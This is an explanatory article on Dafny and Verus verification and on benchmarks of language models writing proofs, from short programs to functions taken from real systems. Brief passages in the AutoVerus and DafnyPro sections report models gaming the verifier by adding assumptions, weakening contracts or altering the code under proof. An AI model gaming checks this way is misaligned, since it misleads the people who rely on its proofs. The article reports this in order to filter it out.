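# Language models and verified code in Verus and Dafny: short benchmark programs compared with real systems

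## How Verus and Dafny check programs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the code must do, for every input and every possible run. Testing covers only the runs that somebody tries. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust, a language that many programmers use for operating systems and other low-level software. With either tool, the source file holds the executable code, its specification, and proof annotations that serve only to help the verifier. The compiler discards the specification and annotations.

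Writing proof annotations takes the most effort. Verified operating-system and storage code usually has several times as many lines of proof as of program, and few people can write these proofs. Researchers have therefore turned to language models such as Claude and GPT. Proof writing suits these models in one respect, because the verifier checks the result and a wrong proof normally wastes time but does no other harm.

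### A search loop and its invariant

The Dafny method below looks for the number `x` in an array `s`. It follows an example from the Dafny project's introductory guide but uses different names.

```
method IndexOf(s: array<int>, x: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0 ==> r < s.Length && s[r] == x
  ensures r < 0 ==> forall j :: 0 <= j < s.Length ==> s[j] != x
{
  r := 0;
  while r < s.Length
    invariant 0 <= r <= s.Length
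    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < r ==> s[j] != x
  {
    if s[r] == x { return; }
    r := r + 1;
  }
  r := -1;
}
```

The `ensures` lines are postconditions, facts that the method guarantees when it returns. `==>` means "implies", so if the result `r` is zero or more, it is a valid position and `x` is there, and if `r` is negative, `x` is not in the array. A method can also have preconditions, marked `requires`, which callers must satisfy before the call, but this method needs none. Preconditions and postconditions together form the method's contract.

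The two `invariant` lines are proof annotations. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop and after each pass. Dafny needs one because the number of passes is not known in advance, and the proof must hold for any number.

Without the two invariants, Dafny reports that it cannot prove one of the postconditions, although the code is correct. After the loop, the verifier has the fact that `r < s.Length` is false, but no facts about the elements the loop has passed over. Restoring only the second invariant produces a different error. That invariant refers to `s[j]` for every `j` below `r`, and without a bound on `r`, the access might be out of range. The first invariant supplies that bound.

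With both in place, the verifier has a handful of things to check:

- On entry `r` is 0. The first invariant is plainly true, and so is the second, because there are no positions below 0.
- If a pass finds `x` at position `r`, the method returns, and the first postcondition holds.
- If a pass does not find `x`, both invariants must still hold after `r` goes up by one.
- When the loop ends, `r` is at least the length (the loop condition failed) and at most the length (the first invariant), so it equals the length. The second invariant now covers the whole array, which is what the method needs before it returns -1.
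- The loop must end. The distance from `r` to the end of the array shrinks on each pass and cannot go below zero. Dafny works this out without help.

The verifier turns each of these obligations into a logical formula. Writing n for the length of the array, the formula for a pass that does not find `x` is:

(0 ≤ r ≤ n) ∧ (∀j: 0 ≤ j < r → s[j] ≠ x) ∧ (r < n) ∧ (s[r] ≠ x) → (0 ≤ r+1 ≤ n) ∧ (∀j: 0 ≤ j < r+1 → s[j] ≠ x)

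Verus and Dafny pass the formula to an SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas automatically. Both normally use one called Z3. In effect, the solver looks for values of r, n, x and s that make the left side true and the right side false. If it proves that none exist, the obligation holds for arrays of every length, and the programmer doesn't need to write anything more to prove it.

Formulas with "for every" (the ∀ above) are harder than this example suggests. No algorithm can settle all of them, so solvers use heuristics. *Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual one, which matches patterns called triggers. Given a fact about f(x) for every x, the solver applies it to 3 only when f(3) appears during the search. If the right expression never appears, the solver misses a step that a person would find obvious, and the programmer has to add an assertion containing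 that expression. If too many expressions match, the solver runs out of time.

An error message can therefore mean that the code is wrong, or only that the solver did not find a proof, and according to the Dafny guide it can be difficult to tell which. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) reports that seemingly small changes to a proof can alter the solver's performance, and that a program can fail verification as a whole even though each of its obligations passes in isolation.

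### One function at a time

Both tools check each function separately. When a function calls another, the verifier uses the contract of the called function and ignores its body.

The Verus guide illustrates this with a function, `octuple`, that multiplies a number by 8 by doubling it three times. The number is an 8-bit integer, which can hold only values from -128 to 127, so Verus rejects the function for possible overflow. A precondition that limits the input to between -16 and 15 removes the error. Verus then rejects any caller that passes 20 and accepts one that passes 10. But it still cannot prove that the caller passing 10 gets 80 back, because it does not use the body of `octuple` when it checks the caller. It can prove this once the programmer adds a postcondition stating that the result is 8 times the input.

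Checking calls against contracts alone keeps each solver query small, and without it large programs would be impractical to verify. But somebody must write contracts strong enough for every caller. The Dafny guide has a method that computes absolute values, with a contract that guarantees only a result of zero or more. No caller can use that contract to prove that the absolute value of 3 is 3, and a method that always returned 0 would also satisfy it. In a large project, a contract that is slightly too weak causes a proof to fail somewhere else, perhaps in a file that the contract's author has never opened.

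The verifier can normally expand the definition of a function that exists only for use in specifications. A developer can make the definition closed, which hides its body from other modules.

### Lemmas

The solver cannot prove some true facts without help because the proof takes too many steps. Dafny's *Lemmas and Induction* gives the example of an array of non-negative numbers in which each element is at most one smaller than the one before it. If an element is 7, the next zero is at least seven places further on, so a search for zero can safely skip ahead. Dafny does not accept the loop invariant for this search, because the precondition relates only neighbouring elements and the skip depends on elements that are far apart.

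The remedy is a lemma, a separately proved fact that other proofs can use. In Dafny, a lemma is written like a method whose postcondition is the fact to be proved. Calling the lemma just before the skip makes the fact available at that line, and the compiler erases the call. The lemma needs its own proof, which here is a loop that walks from one element to the next and tracks a lower bound on the values.

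Other lemmas need induction, where the proof for one case relies on a smaller case. Suppose a function counts the true values in a list by checking the first item and then counting the rest. The count for two joined lists should equal the sum of their separate counts. Dafny cannot prove this directly, because it expands a recursive definition only a couple of times and the first list may be long. The programmer proves the lemma by having it call itself on the first list minus its first item. Dafny can rely on the result of that call because it also proves that the calls eventually end.

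Checking these proofs is easy once they exist, but the verifier gives little help with the hard part, which is thinking of the lemma. *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses GPT-4o to write Verus proofs. It compares Verus with interactive provers such as Lean, where the remaining goal changes after every step and a user can see whether the step helped. Verus reports which condition failed, but it is much harder to tell from this whether the latest attempt came closer to a proof.

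### What an accepted proof guarantees

When Dafny accepts the search method above, it has proved that every call ends, every array access stays in range, and both postconditions hold on return. The proof covers all arrays, which testing could not do.

A successful check does not establish that the contract is the right one. For example, the postconditions above do not require the method to return the first position of `x`. A method that searched from the far end would also pass, and a program that needed the first match would then be verified but wrong. The contract also sets no limit on running time.

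Lattuada and colleagues list what a Verus user still has to trust: the top-level specification, the verifier, the solvers and the Rust compiler. Only human readers check the top-level specification. Contracts between verified functions inside a system are less of a concern, because the verifier checks that each function meets its contract and that its callers' proofs work with what the contract guarantees.

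Programmers can also deliberately skip some checks. The statement `assume` makes Verus accept a fact without proof. The Verus guide shows that after `assume(false)`, the verifier will accept that 2 + 2 is 5. People use `assume` in unfinished proofs and remove it later. Another marker makes Verus accept a function's contract without checking its body, which lets verified code connect to unverified code such as printing. Skipped checks matter more when a language model writes the proof. Yang and colleagues found that models would add assumptions, or change the specification or the code under proof, so their system filters out such attempts before counting successes.

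### IronFleet and the cost of a verified system

A verified system is complete, working software with a proof that its code meets a top-level specification. *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2015) is the standard early example in Dafny. It presented two distributed systems, which are programs that run on several machines and coordinate by sending messages. IronRSL keeps identical copies of a service on several machines so that the service survives failures. IronKV spreads a table of keys and values across machines for speed.

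The 34-line specification of IronKV describes an ordinary table, as if there were only one machine. The team proved in two stages that the real code meets this specification. They first proved that an abstract protocol, in which machines exchange messages, behaves as the table does. They then proved that the code on each machine follows the protocol. The first stage relies on statements about the whole system, such as that every key belongs to exactly one machine or one message in transit. Each such statement must be an inductive invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and every possible step preserves it.

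Hawblitzel and colleagues count 1,400 lines of specification, 5,114 lines of executable code and 39,253 lines of proof in the two systems and their shared libraries, or nearly eight lines of proof for each line of executable code. The ratio is 3.6 to 1 within the implementation layer alone. Much of the remaining proof concerns the protocols, including about 10,000 lines to show that the systems eventually make progress. Counting the contracts of internal functions as proof inflates the proof total somewhat. The work took about 3.7 person-years, including the time to develop the method. Checking everything in sequence took 395 minutes of computer time.

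In return, both systems worked the first time the team ran them, apart from unverified parts such as the client program. Here too, the guarantee depends on the specifications, a short main loop, Dafny, Microsoft's .NET software, Windows and the hardware. It also assumes that the network may lose, delay or duplicate messages but never alters them.

### How Dafny and Verus differ

Dafny, the older of the two, aims to automate as much as possible. It chooses broad triggers, which give the solver many chances to finish a proof without help. This is convenient for small programs, but Lattuada and colleagues argue that on large ones the solver gets so many irrelevant facts that it times out. Verus picks as few triggers as it can and removes definitions that a module does not use before it sends anything to the solver.

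The other large difference is in how the two tools handle memory. In most languages two names can refer to the same piece of data, so a verifier must determine whether a change through one name affects the other. Rust's type system lets only one variable own an object at a time, which settles most such questions before verification begins. Lattuada and colleagues tested the effect with repeated changes to four linked lists. Dafny's checking time grew steeply with the number of changes, while each extra change added about 1.6 milliseconds to Verus's.

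Verus often requires more annotation in exchange. By default it checks a loop as a separate function, without the preconditions of the surrounding code. Verus' *Loops and invariants* shows a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a 32-bit integer. The function already has a precondition that the total will fit, but the programmer must repeat it in the loop invariant. AutoVerus gives the example of a function that counts the digits in a string. The proof needs two seemingly obvious assertions about slices of the string, because Verus does not apply many facts about sequences until an assertion mentions them.

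It would be a mistake to conclude that Verus proofs are longer in general. Lattuada and colleagues rewrote the part of IronKV that runs on each machine and compared it with the Dafny original:

| IronKV, code on each machine | Dafny | Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of executable code | 1,923 | 1,533 |
| Lines of proof | 8,070 | 4,509 |
| Checking time, one core | 445 s | 41 s |
| Total size of solver queries | 352 MB | 17 MB |

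Some of the saving comes from other features, such as Rust macros that generate repetitive proofs, and people rewriting a finished system have the benefit of hindsight. Still, the extra annotations that Verus requires on small programs did not lead to a longer proof for this larger one.

Language models have also had less Verus code than Dafny code to learn from. In 2024, Yang and colleagues counted fewer than ten Verus projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with hundreds for established tools such as Dafny.

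### Three scales of task

Tests of language models on this kind of work come in three sizes.

A short-program task is a self-contained problem, usually a single function with a few lines of specification, like the search method above. The model receives the code and the specification and must supply the proof annotations. AutoVerus came with 150 of these tasks. Short programs were also what was available to researchers. Yang and colleagues tried to extract single functions from real Verus projects but gave up because each function depended on too much other code.

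To build *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) had Verus log every definition it used to check a function, then assembled those definitions into one file. The benchmark has 849 of these system-function tasks from eight projects. Each task is to prove one function or lemma from a real verified system, with the rest of the system given. The average file is 954 lines long, including 498 lines of specification, whereas three earlier sets of short programs average between 8 and 25 lines of specification. The proofs also differ in kind. System functions average fewer than one loop per ten functions, compared with about one per short program, but they average 2.6 helper lemmas, which support a larger proof, compared with fewer than one per short program. File length varies widely between projects, from 84 lines per file for a temporal logic library to 4,016 for a controller that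 manages computing clusters.

In the normal version, the model may use the human-written helper lemmas but is not shown their proofs. For 460 of the functions, a no-lemma task also removes those lemmas, so the model has to work out how to break the proof into pieces.

A whole-repository task counts as solved only if every specification in a project of several modules has a proof, so a model could prove nine functions in ten and score zero. VeruSAGE-Bench has a "repo-level" track, but the name is misleading in this respect because each task requires only one proof. The track puts each function back among the project's original files, so the model must find the relevant definitions.

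## Results on short, self-contained programs

Researchers have tested models on three tasks with short programs. In the first, the model receives finished code with its contract and only has to add the proof annotations. In the second, it receives only the contract and has to write both the code and the proof. The third and most demanding task starts from a description in English, so the model has to write the contract as well.

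VeriContest, a benchmark of competitive-programming problems in Rust released in May 2026, uses the same problems to test writing code, specifications and proofs, separately and together. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the results for GPT-5.5 with one attempt at each problem. The model wrote working code from the English description for 92% of the problems and a correct specification for 48%. When given the code and the specification, it produced a proof that Verus accepted for 14%. It completed all three steps from the description alone for 5%.

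### Filling in annotations in Dafny

DafnyBench, which Loughridge and colleagues released in June 2024, is the usual test of how well models fill in Dafny annotations. They took 782 verified programs, many of them from GitHub, and removed the assertions and loop invariants. The model has to supply annotations that make Dafny accept each program again, though they don't have to match the originals. In the search method from the previous section, the model would have to supply the two `invariant` lines.

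Two other collections from 2024, Clover and MBPP-Dafny, are easier. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) count about 65 textbook programs in Clover and 164 entry-level tasks in MBPP-Dafny, with around 19 lines of code each. MBPP-Dafny began as a test of writing verified methods from English prompts, but later papers reused its programs for filling in annotations, so a score on it may refer to either task.

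*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) tested all three collections in January 2026. Its system sends Dafny's error messages back to the model and rejects any answer that changes the code itself. It also deletes invariants that Dafny cannot prove and checks whether the rest are enough. The system gives the model eight general hints, such as asserting that a full-length slice of an array equals the whole array. With up to ten attempts per program, Claude 3.5 Sonnet verified 97% of Clover, 98% of MBPP-Dafny and 86% of DafnyBench.

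The model scored 16 points higher on DafnyBench with these changes than without them. Ten of those points came from the hints, none of which concerns a particular program. So many of the earlier failures probably came from unfamiliarity with Dafny's quirks, and the model's reasoning about why the code was correct may have been sound.

Banerjee and colleagues also found faults in DafnyBench. Its checks miss some answers in which the model altered the code, for example by changing `b := a+1` to `b := a`, which inflates scores. Also, 70 of the 782 programs did not compile because removing their annotations had damaged them. Repairing them raised scores by almost four points.

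Later papers have run the same test on newer models. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, reused the original programs and prompts. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, built another system that returns error messages to the model, along with notes on lessons from earlier attempts.

| Date | Model and conditions | DafnyBench programs verified |
|---|---|---|
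| June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, with error messages | 68% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, original prompts | 89% |
| September 2025 | At least one of several models, original prompts | about 96% |
| January 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in DafnyPro, up to 10 attempts | 86% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, one attempt | 54.6% |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | 68.5% |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro in AxDafny, up to 20 attempts | 92.7% |

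The two lowest scores from 2026 are for a single attempt, while the 2024 model could revise its answer, so the percentages alone are not good evidence that there was little progress in those two years. In AxDafny, most of the gain from revision came within the first five rounds.

### AutoVerus and later results in Verus

AutoVerus, the GPT-4o system from 2024, builds a proof in much the way human experts do. The model first writes invariants for every loop. Several specialised prompts then refine them using common tips, such as stating that an array's length stays constant. If Verus still rejects the proof, the system picks one of about ten repair prompts according to the type of error, checks the result, and repeats until a proof passes or time runs out. Along the way, it generates many candidates, ranks them by Verus's feedback, and merges useful pieces from different attempts.

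The digit counter from the previous section shows why the refinement and repair phases are useful. One of its invariants is that the count never exceeds the number of characters read so far. This invariant serves only to let Verus rule out overflow, and it is easy to overlook until verification fails.

Yang and colleagues tested AutoVerus on VerusBench, their set of 150 tasks, which they translated mainly from Clover, MBPP (the Python exercises behind MBPP-Dafny) and Diffy, a collection of array programs. AutoVerus proved 137 of them, or 91%. Prompting GPT-4o directly produced 67 proofs, even though this baseline had more time, more model calls, and a prompt containing the solutions to three of the tasks. The large difference therefore came from AutoVerus's procedure for using the model.

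Later VerusBench scores are hard to rank for the same reason. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model more than a year newer than GPT-4o, under a measure that allows 100 samples and five rounds of debugging. A much smaller open-weight model, fine-tuned on Verus proofs, reached 83% at about 2% of the cost. *KVerus* (2026) reports 132 of 150 for its own system but only 87 for AutoVerus. That is two fewer than the baseline in the same comparison and 50 fewer than the original AutoVerus paper reported.

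HumanEval-Verus has longer proofs than VerusBench. In a side experiment to VeruSAGE-Bench, Yang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval-Verus with a coding agent that could run Verus, search its standard library and decide when to stop. It proved 92% of 74 tasks. On versions of 27 tasks with the lemmas removed, it proved 20 (74%). The missing lemmas may not explain the whole drop, because functions that need lemmas are probably harder to begin with.

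By October 2026, annotation filling on short programs was close to solved. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the code and specifications of all 1,007 VeriContest problems into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. This result can't be fairly compared with GPT-5.5's 14%, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt and no verifier, while Opus 5.5 could run Lean any number of times and see what remained to be proved.

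However, the result does not seem to depend on Lean. The team also ran Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's own Verus protocol, and it solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. A smaller experiment compared two model generations on a sample of ten theorems, with the same tools and limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, and Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every reasoning setting above the lowest.

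### Writing the code as well as the proof

Bursuc and colleagues use the word vericoding for writing code and proof together from a formal specification. Their September 2025 benchmark contains 3,029 specifications in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. One Verus task is a function that adds two numbers stored as lists of bits. Its contract requires the result to be a valid list of bits whose value equals the sum of the two inputs. The model has to write the addition, find the loop invariants and prove any lemmas it needs about the values of such lists.

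The headline success rates, 82% in Dafny and 44% in Verus, are the shares of tasks that at least one of nine models solved. On most tasks, each model had five attempts. The best single models were Claude Opus 4.1 in Dafny, with 67.5%, and GPT-5 in Verus, with 30.9%.

Part of the gap between the languages exists because Verus is harder for models. They have less Verus code to learn from, and they must prove that Rust's fixed-size integers never overflow, whereas Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit. But the two rates also come from different sets of tasks. After quality checks, 2,334 Dafny and 2,166 Verus tasks remained, and most of the Verus ones were machine translations. Bursuc and colleagues found many weak specifications among them, and the translations often confused Rust's number types with the unbounded ones that Verus uses in specifications.

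The results by source suggest that translation had a large effect. Of the 172 VerifiedCogen tasks, which people originally wrote for Verus, at least one model solved 78% in Verus and 96% in Dafny. For the HumanEval tasks, originally in Python, the figures were 26% and 93%. The original Verus tasks may also have been easier, or more familiar from training, so the comparison is only suggestive. *AlgoVeri*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, provides a more even test by using identical contracts for 77 classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

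Breen and colleagues chose harder problems, 250 of them from programming competitions, and supplied the English description along with the Dafny contract. GPT-5.5 verified 11.6% of the problems on its first attempt. With up to 20 attempts, AxDafny verified 56.4%, including 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

The team then compiled the verified solutions to the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the competition's own tests. Only 38 of 127 passed. The others ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The contracts did not limit running time, so the model could choose a slow method that was easier to prove correct. Dafny's translation into Python also caused some of the delay.

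### Starting without a formal contract

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, gave models finished Dafny code, comments in English and a few tests, which is closer to what a working programmer has. The models had to write the contracts and all the proof annotations. Dafny checked each test by proving the expected result from the method's contract instead of running the test, so a test failed if the contract was too weak.

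The team ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together and gave them the error messages from the better answer after each round. The pair produced accepted annotations for 47% of the 110 programs in the first round and for 108 (98.2%) within eight rounds. Opus 4.5 alone reached 96.4% within ten rounds. The two programs the pair did not solve were a fast method for computing powers modulo a number, where the human solution used 4 lemmas, and a prime factorisation, where it used 10.

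Faria and colleagues also compared by hand the models' contracts with those of experts, and found them logically equivalent for 106 of the 110 programs. This is a good result, but the models had the finished code and the tests to guide them.

Results are less certain when the model has only a description of the problem. Erfan and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 11 problems from an online programming judge. Nearly every attempt failed when the model received only the description. When the team also provided a method signature (the names and types of the inputs and outputs) and returned Dafny's error messages, Gemma 4 31B produced verified solutions to 10 of the 11 problems and GPT-OSS 120B to 9. With so few problems, a single one changes a model's success rate by about nine percentage points.

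*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) cites scores on a larger sample, the VeriContest problems that come from LeetCode, a programming practice site. GPT-5.5 produced verified Rust code from the problem description for 5.5% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 1.9%. These scores are for a single attempt, and both models are older than Opus 5.5.

### Retries, public solutions and weak contracts

Most of the high scores allow several attempts, which is reasonable when a verifier checks every answer. The study by Faria and colleagues separates the benefit of retrying from that of feedback. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together solved 57% of the programs in five independent attempts, and 94.5% in five rounds with error messages. A score that combines nine models is harder to interpret because a user would have to run all nine to obtain it.

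Another concern is that models may have seen the solutions during training. DafnyBench draws on public GitHub projects, and 85 of the 110 programs in Faria and colleagues' study come from a public version of MBPP-Dafny. The team looked for signs of memorisation in two ways:

- They ran GPT-4, whose training data ends before those projects appeared. In five independent attempts it solved 29%, compared with 36% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off. They argue that the gap is about what one would expect between models of such different ages.
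- They included ten newly written programs. Once they had accounted for the length and complexity of each program, its origin made no significant difference to the success rate.

Neither check is strong. One covers only ten programs, and the comparison with GPT-4 depends on a guess about how much better the newer model should be. VeriContest's Lean proofs offer some further reassurance, because a model cannot copy a Verus proof into Lean, although it could reuse an invariant from its training data.

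Weak contracts can inflate scores even without cheating. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful answers across their three languages and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. The models had given valid solutions to easier problems than the researchers intended. The risk is greater when the model writes its own contract, because it could write the postcondition `true`, which any program that terminates without errors satisfies. For this reason, Erfan and colleagues also ran their verified programs on test cases from uDebug, a site where competitive programmers share difficult inputs.

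Despite these reservations, the scores show that current models can usually supply the loop invariants and routine assertions for a few dozen lines of code when given the contract. They are weaker evidence about proofs that need many intermediate steps. Faria and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for analyzing yes-or-no outcomes, to 1,540 combinations of program and model configuration. Other things being equal, each extra line of code lowered the odds of success by about 7%, and each extra proof helper in the human solution, such as an assertion or a lemma, lowered them by about 44%.

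The short programs in that study needed fewer than two such helpers on average, so their high success rate is a poor predictor of success on code that needs many more. AutoVerus had proved 91% of VerusBench with GPT-4o, but it proved only 20% of the system-function tasks when Yang and colleagues ran it with o4-mini.

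## Results on single functions taken from real systems

Until late 2025, models that did well on short Verus programs did badly on code from real projects. AutoVerus with OpenAI's o4-mini scored 20% on VeruSAGE-Bench, which was typical, and the score with GPT-4o on an earlier benchmark, RVBench, was almost the same. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, proved 94% of the tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench. Most of that increase came from better models, but the test conditions also changed.

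### RVBench and RagVerus

For *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models*, Zhong and Si (2025) took 755 functions from four Verus projects and deleted their proof annotations for a model to supply. Just over half of the functions come from VeriSMo, a security module for virtual machines that hold confidential data. Verus checks the model's answer inside the original project. The human proof relies on lemmas or other proof functions from the same project in 673 of the tasks, compared with none in VerusBench.

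The two researchers also built RagVerus, which adds a search step to AutoVerus's method. Before GPT-4o writes a proof, RagVerus retrieves up to three similar functions with finished proofs, along with lemma contracts and type definitions that seem relevant. It then calls GPT-4o up to four times per task, twice for drafts and up to twice for repairs.

| RVBench project | Tasks | Proved with repair only | Proved with repair and retrieval |
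|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSMo | 383 | 59 | 75 |
| Vest (parsing library) | 214 | 25 | 39 |
| IronKV | 129 | 21 | 27 |
| Anvil (cluster controllers) | 29 | 6 | 12 |
| All | 755 | 111 (15%) | 153 (20%) |

On VeriSMo, the whole gain from retrieval came from the 52 tasks whose proofs need no other proof functions. Of the 331 tasks whose proofs do need them, GPT-4o proved 52 both with and without retrieval. On IronKV, retrieval raised the number of such tasks proved from 17 to 23.

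A further experiment on IronKV suggests that finding the right lemmas was not the main obstacle. Zhong and Si gave GPT-4o the contracts of the lemmas that the human proof uses, instead of those their search had found. It proved 22 of the 129 tasks, one more than with no retrieval. The differences are small and come from single runs, but a model that could use the lemmas well should have gained more than one task from being given the right ones.

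The budget also lowered the scores. Some of the human proofs have more than 80 lines of annotations, and Zhong and Si suspect that producing one of these would take hundreds of rounds of repair. In May 2026, *KVerus*, another system that searches a project for relevant lemmas, had a reported score of 51.0% across several repository-level benchmarks.

### How VeruSAGE-Bench prepares its tasks

Each file in VeruSAGE-Bench contains every definition that the proof needs, so the model doesn't have to search for relevant code. Yang and colleagues left out functions that Verus can prove without annotations. They then deleted all the proof annotations from each file, including those of neighbouring functions, so that the model has no finished proofs from the project to imitate.

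The function to be proved keeps its code and contract. In the normal tasks, Verus accepts the helper lemmas without checking them, so the model has to prove only that function. A failure means that the model could not write the proof, whereas in RVBench it could also mean that the search missed something.

The 849 tasks come from eight projects:

- NRKernel (204 tasks) is the part of an operating system that manages page tables, which the processor uses to translate a program's memory addresses into physical ones. The code has to set individual bits correctly.
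- Anvil (167 tasks) is a framework for controllers in Kubernetes, a system that manages clusters of machines. Its proofs cover liveness, meaning that something good eventually happens, as well as safety, meaning that nothing bad ever does. Of these tasks, 104 come from its library for reasoning about time and 63 from the controllers themselves.
- Atmosphere (157 tasks) is an operating-system kernel.
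- IronKV (118 tasks) is the Verus version of the key-value store from IronFleet.
- The memory allocator (89 tasks) is a Rust version of mimalloc, which hands out pieces of memory to programs and takes them back.
- The storage project (63 tasks) must recover correctly from a crash at any moment.
- The node replication library (29 tasks) keeps several copies of a data structure consistent.
- Vest (22 tasks) converts data to and from binary formats.

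Yang and colleagues excluded some of the most specialised code from the benchmark, namely functions that use Verus's macros for describing concurrent systems as state machines or its permission-based interfaces for unsafe data types. This affects the memory allocator and the node replication library, so a high score on those two projects does not cover the hardest parts of their code. A newer benchmark, *VerusWeave* (2026), focuses on repairing proofs of concurrent Verus programs.

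### Verified storage as an example

In *PoWER Never Corrupts* (2025), LeBlanc, Lorch and colleagues present a method for proving that stored data survives a crash. They apply it to two systems, a key-value store in Verus and a notary service in Dafny, and both verify in under a minute.

Ordinary contracts describe only the start and end of a call, so they do not cover a crash in the middle of a function. Earlier projects handled such crashes by adding special logic to the verifier or building libraries on top of it. LeBlanc and colleagues put an extra precondition on the operation that writes to storage. Before every write, the programmer has to prove that the system could recover from whatever state a crash might leave the storage in.

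The project uses persistent memory, which keeps its contents without power and saves data in 8-byte chunks. If the power fails during a write, any combination of those chunks may have been saved. An interrupted write of a 32-byte record that fills four chunks can therefore leave the memory in any of 2⁴ = 16 states, including those where all or none of the record was saved.

In simplified form, the precondition for writing the bytes b at address a is:

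∀s: partial(s, d, a, b) → permitted(s)

Here d is the saved content before the write. The formula partial(s, d, a, b) is true if every chunk of s has either its old content or the content that the complete write would give it. The programmer defines which states are permitted. For adding a record b to a log, a state s is permitted if

rec(s) = rec(d) or rec(s) = rec(d) + b

where rec is the recovery function, which reconstructs the log from the raw bytes. After a crash, the log must contain the whole new record or no part of it.

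A programmer could satisfy this by first writing the record to free space beyond the end of the log. Recovery ignores that space, so it returns the old log from all 16 states. The program then waits until the record is safely stored and updates the length of the log with a single 8-byte write. That write fits in one chunk, so it either happens completely or not at all. LeBlanc and colleagues provide lemmas for both kinds of write. For the first kind, the programmer has to prove only that recovery does not depend on the bytes at the addresses being written.

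The specification also allows for a limited number of corrupted bits. Data that the program reads may therefore differ from what it wrote, and the proof can treat it as correct only after the code has compared it with a checksum. But a crash can occur after the new data is saved and before its checksum is, so the project keeps two copies, each with its own checksum, and an 8-byte switch that selects the current one.

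A proof about one function that writes to storage therefore depends on definitions of partial writes, permitted states, recovery and corruption, all of which are outside the function.

### Long specifications and few loops

Yang and colleagues compared their tasks with earlier sets of short programs, including VerusBench and HumanEval-Verus:

| Average per task | VerusBench | HumanEval-Verus | VeruSAGE-Bench |
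|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of specification | 8 | 25 | 498 |
| Lines of proof | 11 | 29 | 54 |
| Lines of loop invariants | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Helper lemmas | 0.07 | 0.96 | 2.6 |

The proofs are about five times as long as in VerusBench, but the specifications are about sixty times as long, so what a model has to read grows much more than what it has to write. The averages overstate the difficulty of the typical task. Among the 688 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved, the median human-written proof was only nine lines long.

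Loop invariants make up most of the proof in VerusBench but less than 2% in VeruSAGE-Bench. System proofs rely more on induction, proof by contradiction, and special solvers for bit operations and multiplication. For example, one function in NRKernel has no loop. It takes a number of bits w between 32 and 52 and returns the largest physical address, 2^w - 1. To prove that the result is below 2^52, the programmer adds two assertions about 2^w and has Verus check them with its solver for bit operations. That solver appears in 17% of the VeruSAGE-Bench files and in none of the short-program sets.

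Methods developed on short programs were therefore a poor fit. Most of AutoVerus's prompts concern loops and common types of error, and the system ranks the draft with the fewest errors highest. In a system proof, it is often right to replace one difficult claim with several easier ones, but AutoVerus would reject that step because it temporarily produces more errors.

Training data had the same bias toward programs with loop invariants. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* looked at two sets of Verus programs that researchers had generated to train models. Loop invariants appear in 46% of the programs in one set and 79% in the other, compared with less than 10% in VeruSAGE-Bench.

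### Scores by model

Yang and colleagues tested each model in two ways. In one, a general-purpose coding agent received a short prompt, Verus, a copy of Verus's standard library, and a checker that detects forbidden changes such as an added `assume` or an altered contract. The agent decided when to stop. In the other, the model worked inside a system the team designed for Verus. A planning step chose among more than 16 specialised prompts, such as those for induction and arithmetic, and the system stopped after 20 steps or 20 minutes.

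| Model | Release | General coding agent | Custom Verus system |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 17% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 (open weights) | 2026 | 25% | 45% |

These results are for the normal tasks, with one run per task. The statistical uncertainty is at most ±3.4 percentage points, much smaller than the gaps between most of the models. Some papers give 81% as the best result because they cite the first version of the study, which Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) posted as *VeruSAGE* before they had results for Opus 4.5.

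The choice of model affected scores more than the choice of agent system. With the general coding agent, scores ranged from 17% to 94% across models, while switching to the custom system changed a model's score by at most 24 percentage points. The custom system helped the weaker models, partly by correcting their syntax. With the general agent, 38% of o4-mini's final proofs contained syntax errors, compared with under 1% of Sonnet 4.5's.

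Sonnet 4.5 did worse with the extra guidance, probably because the custom system makes a model fix one error at a time. On one function from the memory allocator, the model needed ten such steps and ran past the 20-minute limit. With the general agent, the model proposed a 53-line change to the 52-line file and had a working proof after three tries and two and a half minutes.

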